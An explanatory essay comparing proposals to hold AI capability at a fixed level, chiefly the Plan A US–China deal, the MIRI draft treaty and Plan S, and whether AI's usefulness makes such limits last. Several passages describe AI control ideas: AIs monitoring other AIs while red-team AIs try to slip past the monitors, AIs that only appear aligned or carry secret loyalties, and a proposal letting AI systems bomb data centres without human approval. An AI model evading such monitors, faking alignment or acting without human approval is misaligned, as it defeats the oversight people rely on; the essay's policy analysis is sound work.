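# Whether a limit on AI capability lasts longer when the AI is more useful

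## What it means to hold AI at a level of capability, and why usefulness matters

A hold on artificial intelligence is an enforced stop to increases in what AI systems can do. Companies would keep running and selling their current models, and customers would keep finding new uses for them, but nobody would train a more capable one. Researchers who fear that humans could lose control of very advanced AI have proposed holds lasting years, so that work on AI safety can catch up with work on AI capability.

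The proposals differ mainly in where they would stop. An early cap would hold AI at or near the level it has reached when governments make the agreement. A late hold would let AI improve until it can do most paid mental work, then stop. Plan A, the US–China deal set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a late hold; its main rival, Plan S, would shut down development of the most advanced models first. AI under a late hold would be worth far more money and affect far more people than AI under an early cap. Whether that would make the limit last longer or end sooner depends more on politics than on computing.

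### What stops and what goes on

A company trains an AI model in data centres full of specialised chips, together known as "compute", and then runs copies of the finished model for its customers. A hold on AI capability restricts training but puts few limits on running finished models.

Proposals for a pause differ in how much else they would stop. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the pause he would choose if everyone shared his views. It would halt all work on raising the general abilities of AI beyond the state of the art, including work on new algorithms that contribute to this, and the manufacture of the chips most useful for large training runs. Engineers could still improve a search product or make a chatbot harder to trick, though Karnofsky conceded that nobody could perfectly separate permitted work from banned work.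 Other versions let chip production continue. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that his team's version of Plan S stops the creation of new AIs but lets companies build data centres to serve the existing ones.

That choice matters a great deal financially. With a fixed model and a growing supply of chips, companies can run more copies, write better software around them and sell them to industries that have barely tried them. Kokotajlo guesses that even if AI progress had halted completely that July, AI would have brought a change on the scale of the internet over the next twenty years. This is only a guess, but it relies on diffusion, the familiar process by which an existing capability spreads into ordinary work and products. Usefulness can therefore keep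 rising for a decade while capability stands still, even if the cap comes early.

### A ladder of levels

Four rungs are enough to place the main proposals.

1. The AI of late 2026 completes long pieces of software work by itself, but it has not replaced the research staff of the companies that make it.
2. Near-human AI does most paid mental work about as well as a competent person. No standard test marks this rung. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines two milestones in the region, both about AI research itself: an Automated Coder could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project, and a Superhuman AI Researcher could replace its human researchers as well.
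3. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Kokotajlo's plain version is that it resembles people, only cheaper and faster, with a population that grows as quickly as factories can turn out chips and robots.
4. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually everything.

The AI Futures Project defines that last "much better" to mean that a superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. If a median lawyer scored 100 on some test of legal skill and the best lawyer scored 130, a superintelligence would score 190. Most professions have no such test, so the definition gives only a rough idea of the gap.

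An early cap that governments agreed at the end of 2026 would sit on the lowest rung, and a late hold would sit on the second or third. Real systems don't fit these rungs neatly. A model can be excellent at code and poor at a task a child can do, and a narrow tool for designing drugs may be very useful without raising the usual worries about control. An agreement would therefore need a list of what AI may and may not do, and people would argue over what it should include.

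### Why stop at all, and why some would stop late

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, makes the general case for what he calls capability restraint in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to act as people intend, even when it is powerful enough to do otherwise.) He argues that before people build each new generation of AI, they need to make sure it will not destroy or disempower them. That takes time, even if AIs do most of the research. If developers run out of time and go ahead anyway, humanity may not survive. Someone who thinks this danger is fantasy has no reason to accept the argument, and Carlsmith sets that objection aside without trying to answer it.

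Delay also has a downside, because safe superintelligence might save many lives and reduce other dangers. Carlsmith offers a rough calculation. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, a risk of 0.75 per cent per person, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks entirely, another year of waiting would be worth it as long as that year cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. The result depends on how fast safety research moves during the hold, and a hold that also froze that research would not be worth it by this calculation.

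The case for stopping late is that the AIs would then be capable enough to help with safety research. Human safety researchers are few and slow, and Carlsmith sees safety research by AIs as the key use of the time gained by a hold. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade of purely human research would probably not be enough, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers of human ability, thinking a hundred times faster than people, might plausibly finish in a few years. This plan needs AIs that are already fairly well aligned before it can use them to solve alignment.

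The idea is older than Plan A. Scott Alexander's 2023 essay *Pause For Thought*, which surveyed a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, described a "surgical pause" just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced systems to study. The weakness of this plan is that nobody may recognise the moment. Karnofsky drew the opposite conclusion in *We’re Not Ready*, arguing that researchers could already learn a great deal from the models of 2023 and that it was hard to rule out catastrophic risks from a modest step up. Companies have taken many such steps since, without catastrophe. That is weak evidence against his caution about the models of that time, and even weaker evidence about how close AI is to becoming dangerous now.

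### Two hypotheses about usefulness

While a hold is in force, the attitude towards it of anyone with some power over it, such as a voter, a company or a finance ministry, depends on their stake in the limit and their reward for breaking it. The stake is what they would lose if the limit ended. The reward is what they expect to gain from more capable AI, after allowing for the danger.

One hypothesis is that as AI becomes more useful, what people stand to lose by going further grows faster than what they stand to gain. If AI were held at a late, highly capable stage, people would have cheap expert help and perhaps an income from taxes on AI, and they would defend the limit to avoid losing these to a reckless next step. The opposing hypothesis is that the potential gain grows faster, because each visible success leads people to think about what the next level might bring, and the profits go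 to the companies best placed to lobby for it. With an early cap, people would benefit less from being patient, but those who want to go on would also resist the cap less strongly. Both hypotheses are compatible with enormous benefits from AI, and which one is right may differ between voters and companies.

Political scientists have studied something close to this, called policy feedback, in which a policy creates groups that defend or attack it. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, reviewed the early research, and one of his examples is Social Security, the American state pension. Today's workers pay for today's pensioners, so a switch to private saving would make one generation pay twice, for its parents' retirement and its own. Pierson argues that this made any major privatisation under Ronald Reagan unthinkable. In Britain, where Labour and Conservative governments had kept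 alternating, no comparable earnings-related scheme had matured, and Margaret Thatcher was able to move a good deal of retirement provision into private hands.

A limit on AI might become locked in the same way. If firms spend ten years arranging their equipment and staff around AI of a fixed level, a sudden jump in capability would make much of that investment worthless, so the firms would have a reason to oppose it. But the British case suggests that lock-in takes years, and it may never start if people expect the limit to end soon, because they will not invest as though it were permanent.

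Some of Pierson's other examples are less encouraging for supporters of a late hold. After Congress first made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand ever better ones. Beneficiaries may campaign to expand a programme as well as to preserve it, and with AI, expansion could mean building a more capable model. Opponents organise as well. When American regulations of the late 1960s and early 1970s affected companies in many industries at once, executives discovered their common interests and built or revived lobbying groups to pursue them. Pierson acknowledges that such cases are illustrations, and that nobody knew how common these effects were.

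How a policy distributes its costs and benefits also matters. A tariff on imported sugar costs each household too little for anyone to join a campaign about it, but it may decide whether a sugar grower's farm survives, so the growers organise. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake so often beat large groups with a little. People tend to need some extra inducement to join a large group, such as the health insurance that the American pensioners' association AARP sold its members. Campbell, in *Policy makes Politics*, credits Theodore Lowi and James Q. Wilson with the related idea that different types of policy produce different patterns of political mobilisation. Wilson classified policies by whether the costs fall on a few people or many, and whether the benefits do.

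A hold on AI at any level of capability looks awkward in these terms. Its main benefit, avoiding a catastrophe, is invisible and spread across everyone alive, while its main cost falls on a few AI companies, their investors and their chip suppliers, who can calculate it precisely. A late hold could add millions of people with visible gains to those defending it, but it would also make the companies richer.

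The pension analogy has a serious gap, though, because ending Social Security would stop the cheques, whereas ending a hold would leave existing AI services in place and very likely add better ones. People who benefit from AI have a reason to support AI, but not necessarily the limit on it. They would have a reason to support the limit if the agreement itself paid for the benefits, for instance through a dividend that would end with it, or if they believed that more capable AI would endanger what they have. Otherwise, a patient who got a good diagnosis from an AI may reasonably conclude that a more capable one would be better still.

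Support for a limit can also come from people who dislike AI. *Pause For Thought* reports the campaigner Holly Elmore's argument that the public in most Western countries already hates AI and wants to stop it. If useful products win those people over, the limit could lose their support. Growing approval of AI in the polls is therefore not, by itself, evidence of growing support for a limit.

### Starting a hold, keeping it, and keeping it at the agreed level

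Usefulness may help an agreement at one stage and hurt it at another. Starting a hold early is easier in one respect, because companies would be giving up profits they have not yet made. But fewer voters will have felt the effects of AI by then, and Carlsmith expects political will to change as those effects reach people's lives. He separates "red-lighting", which stops dangerous development, from "green-lighting", which lets the next step go ahead once it is safe enough. He thinks governments are less likely to adopt a regime that has no serious plan for green-lighting and no room for harmless uses. He admits that this isn't obvious, since "shut it all down" is a simpler demand and may be closer to what many supporters of restraint believe. However, one reader of *We're Not Ready* objected that a pause strict enough to cover hardware for more than ten years would practically dismantle the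 chip designer Nvidia, and that the public would not accept the resulting job losses and stock market fall.

Keeping a hold in place is a different problem, because leaders and their reasons change. Carlsmith gives a toy example with two rival countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent; if the rival does, it is 60 per cent; if both go slowly, it is 10 per cent. Rushing looks sensible if the rival is rushing, but it adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk if the rival is holding back. A country that believes these figures therefore has good reason to hold back when its rival does, even without inspectors. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does.

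But the stability depends on how much leaders could gain by breaking the limit and how dangerous they believe that would be. Ten years of safe, profitable AI might increase the expected gain and reduce the fear, even if the next step were still just as risky. Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours a role-playing exercise in which governments restricted compute for several years and made little progress on safety, until a new American administration lifted the restrictions. He recalled this happening about twice. Role-play is weak evidence about real governments, but it shows one way a limit could end if it has produced little progress.

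An agreement can also stay in force while the level of capability it permits rises. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a hold, though AI that does research could speed it up again. A limit written as a fixed quantity of compute would permit more capable AI each year unless regulators kept lowering it. Each reduction would be a new political fight, and the more valuable AI had become, the more companies would ask for exemptions.

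A limit can also drift below the agreed level. In the debate that *Pause For Thought* covered, Matthew Barnett warned that temporary bans sometimes become permanent, and that regulators can become so strict that an industry practically stops, as happened for decades with American nuclear plant construction. Usefulness may help prevent this, since people who depend on AI every day would probably object if a regulator began to lower the limit.

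## Plan A: a hold at the level of top human experts

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the most detailed case for a late hold, is written as a year-by-year story. In it, the United States and China stop racing each other in 2029, AI development continues more slowly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project calls this a recommendation and not a prediction, and puts the chance that governments will do anything like it at 5 to 20 per cent.

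Under Plan A, most people would grow much richer while the limit was in force, whereas most plans for a pause would require people to give something up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the plan, expects each year of rising wealth to give governments a stronger reason to keep the deal.

### The deal and its rising ceiling

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 American election, and the new president offers China a deal. Kokotajlo described the deal's four principles to 80,000 Hours. First, both countries forbid an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs take over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster. Second, companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though their customers' conversations stay private. Third, because no one is sprinting ahead and there are few secrets, firms in other countries catch up, and no single company or state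 controls all the best AI. Fourth, each side can destroy the other's new data centres, so that if the deal collapses, both return to roughly the compute they had when it began.

The deal starts by stopping all training of new models for about six months in 2029, while engineers adapt existing data centres so that they can serve customers but cannot run large training jobs. Training then resumes in new centres that other countries can monitor, under a ceiling that rises gradually. Most of the rise comes from more compute, which Plan A favours over better algorithms because a government can destroy a data centre but cannot undo the discovery of an algorithm. Companies may still look for better algorithms, but they have to publish what they find, and the Consortium, the story's name for the growing group of member countries, decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use.

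The deal delays AI from reaching the level of top experts from 2030 to the mid-2030s, then holds it there until researchers, helped by a vast workforce of AIs, are satisfied that they have solved alignment. Governments then let development continue, and superintelligence follows in about 2040.

In practice, the ceiling is the most that a company can do without scaring a major power into drastic action, since no treaty clause sets it. Each government regulates its own companies, and the others read the published logs and object if they see something they don't like. Kokotajlo gave the example of a Chinese company that finds a way for AIs to keep learning on the job, which makes them far more capable but breaks the usual alignment techniques. If the Chinese regulator allows it, the Americans can complain, raise tariffs or, if they are frightened enough, destroy China's compute and expect to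 lose their own.

The length of the hold is also undecided. Kokotajlo would extend it if alignment research went badly or if people found the social changes too chaotic. He would consider moving faster if the AIs looked well aligned and the next American administration had already signalled that it did not want a pause. This is sensible, but it means an election could shorten the hold without anybody breaking the agreement. The hold would also most need extending after years of disappointing research, when voters might have the least patience.

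### Why stop at the level of top experts?

Kokotajlo argues that an AI that matches top experts is weak enough that people can probably control it with fairly ordinary methods, but strong enough to transform the economy. "If you can hit that sweet spot and stay there", he said, you get much of the benefit with little of the risk.

The argument about control depends on human judgement. When an AI does a task at human level, an expert can look at the result and say what the right behaviour would have been, so engineers can test their safeguards. Under Plan A, several AIs from different companies would monitor every AI at work, while other AIs would try to slip past the monitors so that engineers could find and fix the gaps. With the AIs under control, researchers would have time to clean up training data and redesign models so that people can follow their reasoning. Kokotajlo hopes that this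 would produce AIs that are honest in every situation anyone has tested, though not provably honest in all others. Far above human level, no expert could reliably grade the work, so engineers could no longer test safeguards this way.

Plan A's authors chose this level because they guess it is about the highest at which AI can still be controlled. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), their reply to a critic, describes the strategy as scaling to roughly the maximum controllable level before pausing. They argue that pausing much lower would slow safety research as well.

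The weak part of the argument is the step from controlling one expert-level AI to controlling enormous numbers of them. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* (2026) quotes a passage of the plan in which 60 million AI agents run continuously at 20 times human speed around 2033. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so each agent would put in the hours of nearly 90 employees, and all the agents together would put in the hours of about five billion. People could check only a tiny sample of that work themselves and would rely on other AIs to check the rest.

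Kokotajlo also reported a more pessimistic view from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. They expect things to go wrong before the sweet spot, because officials will approve AIs that only appear to be aligned. Kokotajlo himself worries most that a regulator will approve something dangerous, most likely in the early years of the deal. He cites a roughly 15 per cent chance that Plan A would end in total catastrophe even if governments adopted it, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The risk is "controllable" only in comparison with a race, which he thinks is more likely than not to end with AIs that turn on people.

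The limit might also never gain the kind of political lock-in that protects state pensions, because everyone living under it would know that the governments that imposed it planned to lift it. Voters would have little reason to want more capable AI if most of the benefit came at the level of top experts, but Plan A goes on to superintelligence, and its ending was strange enough to alarm some readers.

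### Growth, permits and the dividend

A simple example shows why the growth figures are so high. Suppose an economy has 100 units of human labour, which stay constant, and 1 unit of AI labour, which doubles every year. In the first year total labour grows by 1 per cent. When there are 16 units of AI labour, the next doubling adds 14 per cent, and at 128 units it adds 56 per cent. The growth rate then approaches 100 per cent as AI labour comes to make up nearly all labour. The example ignores shortages of land, energy and raw materials. In the scenario, AIs take over desk work first, then physical work as factories produce robots.

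Growth in the story reaches about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33. It would go higher, but governments worry about the upheaval and hold it to roughly one doubling a year by capping the total amount of compute and robots and requiring companies to buy tradable permits. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work.

Permit fees fund the citizens' dividend. According to Benzinga, the American government gives most of the fees to the country's adults, starting with $45,000 each in 2032 and reaching $1 million a year by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The 2032 figure is at least consistent with the rest of the story. The American cap for that year allows 80 million robots, with permits at around $200,000 each. Selling all of those permits in one year would raise $16 trillion, which would cover the cost of about $12 trillion for giving $45,000 to each of some 270 million adults.

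The later figures are harder to interpret because Benzinga does not say whether they are adjusted for price changes. American output is now about $90,000 per person, and four years of growth at 85 per cent would raise it to about $1.05 million. Adults are a little under four-fifths of the population, so paying each of them $1 million would take about three-quarters of the country's output. If the figures are in today's dollars, most of that output would pass through the government's permit sales by 2035. If they are not, the dividend might be worth much less than $1 million is today, although Kokotajlo expects goods to become very cheap, which would let each dollar buy more.

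Growth could also be slower. One sympathetic reviewer of the plan expects 30 to 60 per cent a year, even though he thinks governments would restrict AI less than the plan proposes. Over seven years that would multiply output by 6 to 27, compared with 74 at the plan's rate. The dividend would presumably shrink too, but voters would still see growth at least twice as fast as in the best years of China's boom.

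A larger error would affect public support for the deal. Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and used to work for the British government, thinks the authors move too quickly from AIs that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal and able to replace almost all workers. He does not expect growth to reach even 50 per cent in 2032. The authors reply that they have published detailed arguments for rapid growth and that he did not engage with them. If he is right about robots but AI still replaces office workers on schedule, millions of people would lose their salaries some years before the permits raised enough money to compensate them, and they might well blame the deal.

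### What the authors recommend and what they only expect

Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that everything in the scenario, apart from a short list of key recommendations, is a prediction about what would follow. By that rule, the dividend and the growth figures are predictions, not terms of the treaty. He regrets that readers find it hard to tell predictions from recommendations. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls the whole scenario a wish list.

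The recommendations include the slower pace, the published research, the spread of AI to more companies and countries, the means of destroying new compute, and a dividend. The limit on growth is in the story because the authors think governments would want it, but it is not one of the plan's core principles. Permits on compute and robots pay for the dividend, so its funding depends on a decision to limit growth, which the deal does not require.

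Payments to foreigners fall between the two categories. Plan A recommends foreign aid, but the amounts are what its authors think American politicians would accept. It forecasts that about four billion adults outside the United States and China will get an average of $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035, when Americans will get a hundred times as much. Kokotajlo would prefer equal payments in the long run. If the forecast is right, voters in India or Brazil would have a much smaller stake in the deal than American voters. Yet the plan helps companies in those countries reach the frontier, where they too could break the deal.

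Kokotajlo also predicts, cautiously, that the public would be content. He expects people to enjoy the wealth but find the social change bewildering and scary. He thinks existing political factions would disappear and new ones would fight over different things. The scenario therefore describes a mechanism that might keep voters loyal to the deal, but it isn't evidence that the mechanism would work.

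### Would people paid by the deal defend the ceiling?

A dividend would give people a reason to defend the ceiling, as pension cheques give them a reason to defend Social Security, only if removing the ceiling stopped the payments. Under Plan A, the dividend comes from permits, which limit the total amount of compute and number of robots rather than how capable each AI may be. Permits are valuable because they are scarce, so people who live on the dividend would have good reason to oppose a government that wanted to give permits away.

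They would have no such reason to oppose a smarter model. A more capable AI would probably earn more on the same chip, so companies would bid more for the permit and the dividend would rise. A politician could promise to raise the ceiling so that voters got a bigger dividend, much as American politicians once competed to improve the pensions of Civil War veterans. The dividend might turn voters against the ceiling unless they believed the next model was dangerous.

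The dividend does depend on the deal as a whole surviving. If the deal collapsed and the two sides destroyed their new data centres, the economy that paid for the dividend would go with them. Kokotajlo argues that the longer the deal lasts, the further a return to the compute of 2029 would set back the governments' economies. The prospect of losing the dividend should also make voters afraid of a breakdown with China, but it gives them much less reason to resist a higher ceiling that Washington and Beijing agree on.

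Another advantage of Plan A is that incomes keep rising while AI capability stays fixed. On Benzinga's figures, the dividend nearly doubles each year, on average, between 2032 and 2040, and capability is fixed for about half of that time. People whose income has doubled since last year may be in no hurry for more capable AI, though they might still want things that only a more capable AI could provide. A seventy-year-old, for example, could value a treatment for ageing more than any dividend.

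The companies would have less to gain from a higher ceiling than they do today. A firm that won permission to train a better model would have to publish the recipe, and its rivals would soon sell something similar. Krier complains that forced disclosure would weaken the incentive to invent new algorithms, and the authors answer that this is what they want. A reader of their reply doubted the arrangement would be stable, because AI companies already influence governments and would use that influence to obstruct or cheat. One of the authors responded that the plan could work with less openness. Less openness may be enough for safety, but each secret a company could keep would restore some of its reward for getting ahead.

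Voters might also be unable to defend the ceiling even if they wanted to. Kokotajlo points out that people's political power comes from more than their votes. They have money, they can move abroad, and their country needs them as workers and soldiers. When AIs do the work and robots do the fighting, he says, governments have much less incentive to care about citizens who are just mouths to feed. The dividend would restore people's money but not their leverage, because a government that cut it would lose only votes, whereas an employer who stops paying staff soon loses them.

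Plan A calls for honest AI advisers that would help voters notice if they were losing power, published training methods that would expose AIs with secret loyalties, and limits on the use of AI for persuasion. The team admits it doesn't much like its own proposal on persuasion, a heavy tax. These measures all assume that elections still decide who governs. In one of the team's role-playing exercises, the AIs were well aligned, but the American president still became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Exercises that began with something like Plan A went better on average than the others, but there have been only about ten of them.

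Mass unemployment would thus weaken the people whose loyalty the dividend is supposed to win. Keeping the ceiling would then depend more on governments and companies, and the authors expect AI companies to gain the most from the new economy. A finance ministry that relied on permit sales for revenue would also have reason to welcome a model that made permits more valuable.

### The compute that builds up behind the ceiling

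Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that Plan A would make its own failure more dangerous because of the compute it lets the world build up. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry wooden structures in order to study the fire.

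Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase by 2033 would therefore make it 25 times faster than in 2030, and a ten-thousandfold increase by 2040 would make it 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. Companies would also have a stock of published algorithms that the Consortium had banned, which a cheat could start using at once.

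Davidson thinks this would make the pause unstable and make failure worse. More countries and companies would have the means to reach superintelligence within days, and any government that suspected a rival of trying would be tempted to go first. How much this matters depends on how dangerous a race would have been without Plan A. If an ordinary race were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the risk were 10 per cent, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could create a danger that did not exist before.

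Plan A addresses this problem by having the new compute destroyed if the deal fails. The United States and China would each need regular codes from the other to keep their chips running. The United States might put its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might put its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. If the deal failed, each country would be left with about the compute it had before the deal, and any race would return to about its earlier speed.

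Davidson doubts that a country would destroy another's data centres to punish a violation. He worries that a delay of even a few days in detecting the violation or destroying the machines could be fatal, but he worries most that fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, would also stop a country from punishing a cheat. If America broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own as well. To stop America from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

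China would fall further behind in the race if both countries fell back on their old stocks of compute. Davidson notes that in 2040 it would have a little over half as much compute as the United States, but only about a tenth as much with the old stocks alone. Meanwhile, presidents would change and popular support for the pause might fade. Davidson also recalls that Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips. Companies would lobby far harder against the destruction of most of the economy.

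Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He wants destruction to be so expensive that governments use it only as a last resort, not over a trade dispute. He told 80,000 Hours that the deal might end when a new president who favours AI takes office, alignment research has made real progress, and American companies say they see a safe path to superintelligence. In this scenario, other governments are not convinced, but they think it will probably be fine and are unwilling to wreck their economies, so they let the Americans go ahead. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than a race now, because researchers would have had several more years to understand AI and criticise each other's safety arguments.

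His answer is reasonable as a comparison with a race now, but in giving it he concedes the point about durability. A government will destroy compute only if it fears the violation more than the loss. Suppose destruction would cost 5 per cent of national output in 2031 and 80 per cent in 2039. A violation would then have to look sixteen times as dangerous in 2039 for the threat to destroy compute to be believable. Fear of drastic action holds the ceiling in place. The wealth from AI would make people want to keep the deal, but it would also make governments reluctant to enforce it, so the ceiling would tend to rise as AI became more valuable.

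Davidson suggests two solutions. One is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That might make the threat believable, but voters would have to accept that a machine could end their prosperity by mistake. The other is to reverse the plan, so that governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If this went badly, they could still allow more compute later. Switching from Plan A to such a ban would be harder, because it would mean tearing down machines that people had come to depend on.

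Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be happy with it. He still leans towards adding compute, partly because he thinks new kinds of AI are more dangerous than more copies of a familiar kind. Extra compute would also let companies use safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in readable text instead of in internal numbers that no person can interpret. Davidson agrees that losing this option is a serious drawback of his proposal. The alternative would also produce less economic growth, and so less money for a dividend. That counts against it if prosperity would keep voters loyal, but may be an advantage if enforcement is the weak point.

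### Krier's doubts about political support

Krier thinks Plan A is politically naive. On his reading, the authors' explanation of why China would sign amounts to claiming that the plan fixes everything. He asks whether they know how the Chinese state works, since they expect its public to see what regulators are doing and why. He also thinks many governments will believe that good futures are possible without a slowdown. Trying to impose one, in his view, would turn the race into one between states, which would be more dangerous.

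The authors reply that China is losing the present race. They expect Chinese leaders to realise how bad their position is, and to want a deal, as AI becomes more capable and the United States stays ahead. This is a good reason for a country that is behind to sign, but a weaker reason to stay. By the late 2030s China would have every published algorithm and a much larger share of the world's compute, and the Americans would have seen their lead shrink. The fear that led China to sign would have faded, and Davidson worries that China would then be in a much stronger position to win a new race.

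Krier also fears what governments would do with the powers Plan A gives them. He argues that states have caused more of history's horrors than companies have, and that a system built to detect cheating on the plan would do little to prevent abuse by the officials in charge. The authors answer that an American president can already commandeer an AI company or block the release of its models, and that published research would let the public see what only insiders can see now. They also reject his description of the plan as central planning, because it relies on tradable permits and leaves each country to regulate its own firms. One of them conceded to a reader that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are today, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to behave badly. People who share Krier's fear could turn against the deal however much money it paid them.

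Others doubt that politicians would see the problem as the scenario does. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that the scenario requires the leaders of 2028 to treat AI and rivalry with China as a single issue, when most politicians treat them separately. The reader argued that if the public is angry with AI companies, a candidate could promise to have the government take them over, which would be easier to explain than a treaty with China.

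Kokotajlo now partly accepts a related criticism from the researcher Richard Ngo, who thinks that domestic concerns may drive AI policy more than foreign ones. Large parts of the American public already want strict rules whatever China does, and Kokotajlo now wishes the story had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to follow. He tentatively suggests making the leading companies use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training. He guesses that this would slow progress by a quarter to a half. It would also leave more compute for customers and make AI a little cheaper, so people would see some benefit from the limit immediately.

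## Stopping early: the MIRI draft agreement and Plan S

Plan A lets AI improve for several more years before stopping progress. Supporters of an early cap want governments to act sooner, while AI companies are smaller and people can still use AI without much supervision. An early cap would give up most of the wealth that Plan A relies on to keep voters loyal, so it would need some other source of support.

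The most detailed early cap is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt AI development before AI could automate AI research, and keep the halt in place for decades if necessary. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the text as one example of such an agreement, so another early cap could set different limits.

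### What the draft treaty would ban

Scher and colleagues measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Under their draft, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. A developer using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and have to accept monitoring. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The upper limit is below what companies were already using to train models in 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, from China, took roughly four times the limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took roughly five times. Companies could keep running such models but could not repeat the training runs that produced them.

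As with any fixed compute limit, however, better algorithms would soon let them reach the same level within it. If the compute needed keeps falling by about two-thirds a year, a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train in 2025 could be trained within the limit about 18 months later. At that rate, after ten years the largest permitted training run would match one that needed nearly 60,000 times as much compute at the start.

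Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research on more capable general AI and on anything that would make the treaty harder to verify. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

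Owners would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors can monitor. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Running non-stop at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the upper limit. Inspectors would at first need to visit data centres in person to check that the chips were serving customers and not training new models. Countries that refused to join could expect export controls and then sanctions, and the coalition might go further if one of them seemed close to superintelligence.

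### What would survive, and who could lift the limit

People could keep using the AI they have, and companies could develop new AI for particular jobs, such as driving cars. Factories could keep making AI chips, though the coalition would track the chips.

A stricter treaty would destroy the chips and the factories. Scher and colleagues accept that a country with working data centres could break the agreement and advance quickly, whereas one that had to rebuild the whole industry might need a decade or more. They spared the chips because they wanted a treaty that governments might sign and that preserved the safe uses of AI. So even in proposing an early cap, they accept a somewhat weaker limit in return for a more useful one.

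An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other countries with power over AI development might join later. The coalition could change the compute limits while the treaty was in force. Scher and colleagues want few parties involved in such changes, so that the coalition can respond quickly to new technology. But a company seeking a higher limit would then have only a few governments to persuade.

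The suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions are demanding. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of success, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work for superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse would also be required, as would a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Nobody can measure most of these things precisely, so a government could nearly always find a reason to wait or to go ahead, whichever it preferred.

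Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful new AI, end the American lead and impose losses on industry and financial markets. Inspections might also expose secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers. They consider all this acceptable to avoid even a 10 per cent chance of extinction. A finance minister who puts the chance at one in a thousand might disagree, and the market losses would probably begin on the first day. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages.

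The MIRI draft agreement argues against waiting partly because, once an AI exists that is dangerous merely to run, governments have to control how people use AI as well as how companies train it. Unlike Plan A, with its AI monitors, the draft treaty would burden chip owners and a fairly small number of researchers but leave the typical customer alone, so fewer people should have a grievance. This advantage shrinks as AI improves. The paper proposes stopping before AI can do much AI research by itself, and warns that the treaty might become inadequate if governments delay.

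### Plan S and its variants

Plan S, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz sums up as "Shut It All Down" in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), has no treaty text. He reports that Plan A's authors are sympathetic to it but think it would be unstable and hard to win support for. One of them told a reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

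Plan A's preferred variant is a compromise. Governments would allow no increase in capability for at least three to five years. They would then let AI rise to the level of top experts, and eventually to superintelligence, much more slowly than under Plan A itself, where each step takes about five years. This is an early cap followed by a late hold, and everyone would know from the start that the cap was temporary.

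Its main attraction is its simple opening rule. During the halt, regulators only have to refuse. Under Plan A, they have to judge one new method after another, and a single wrong approval could be disastrous.

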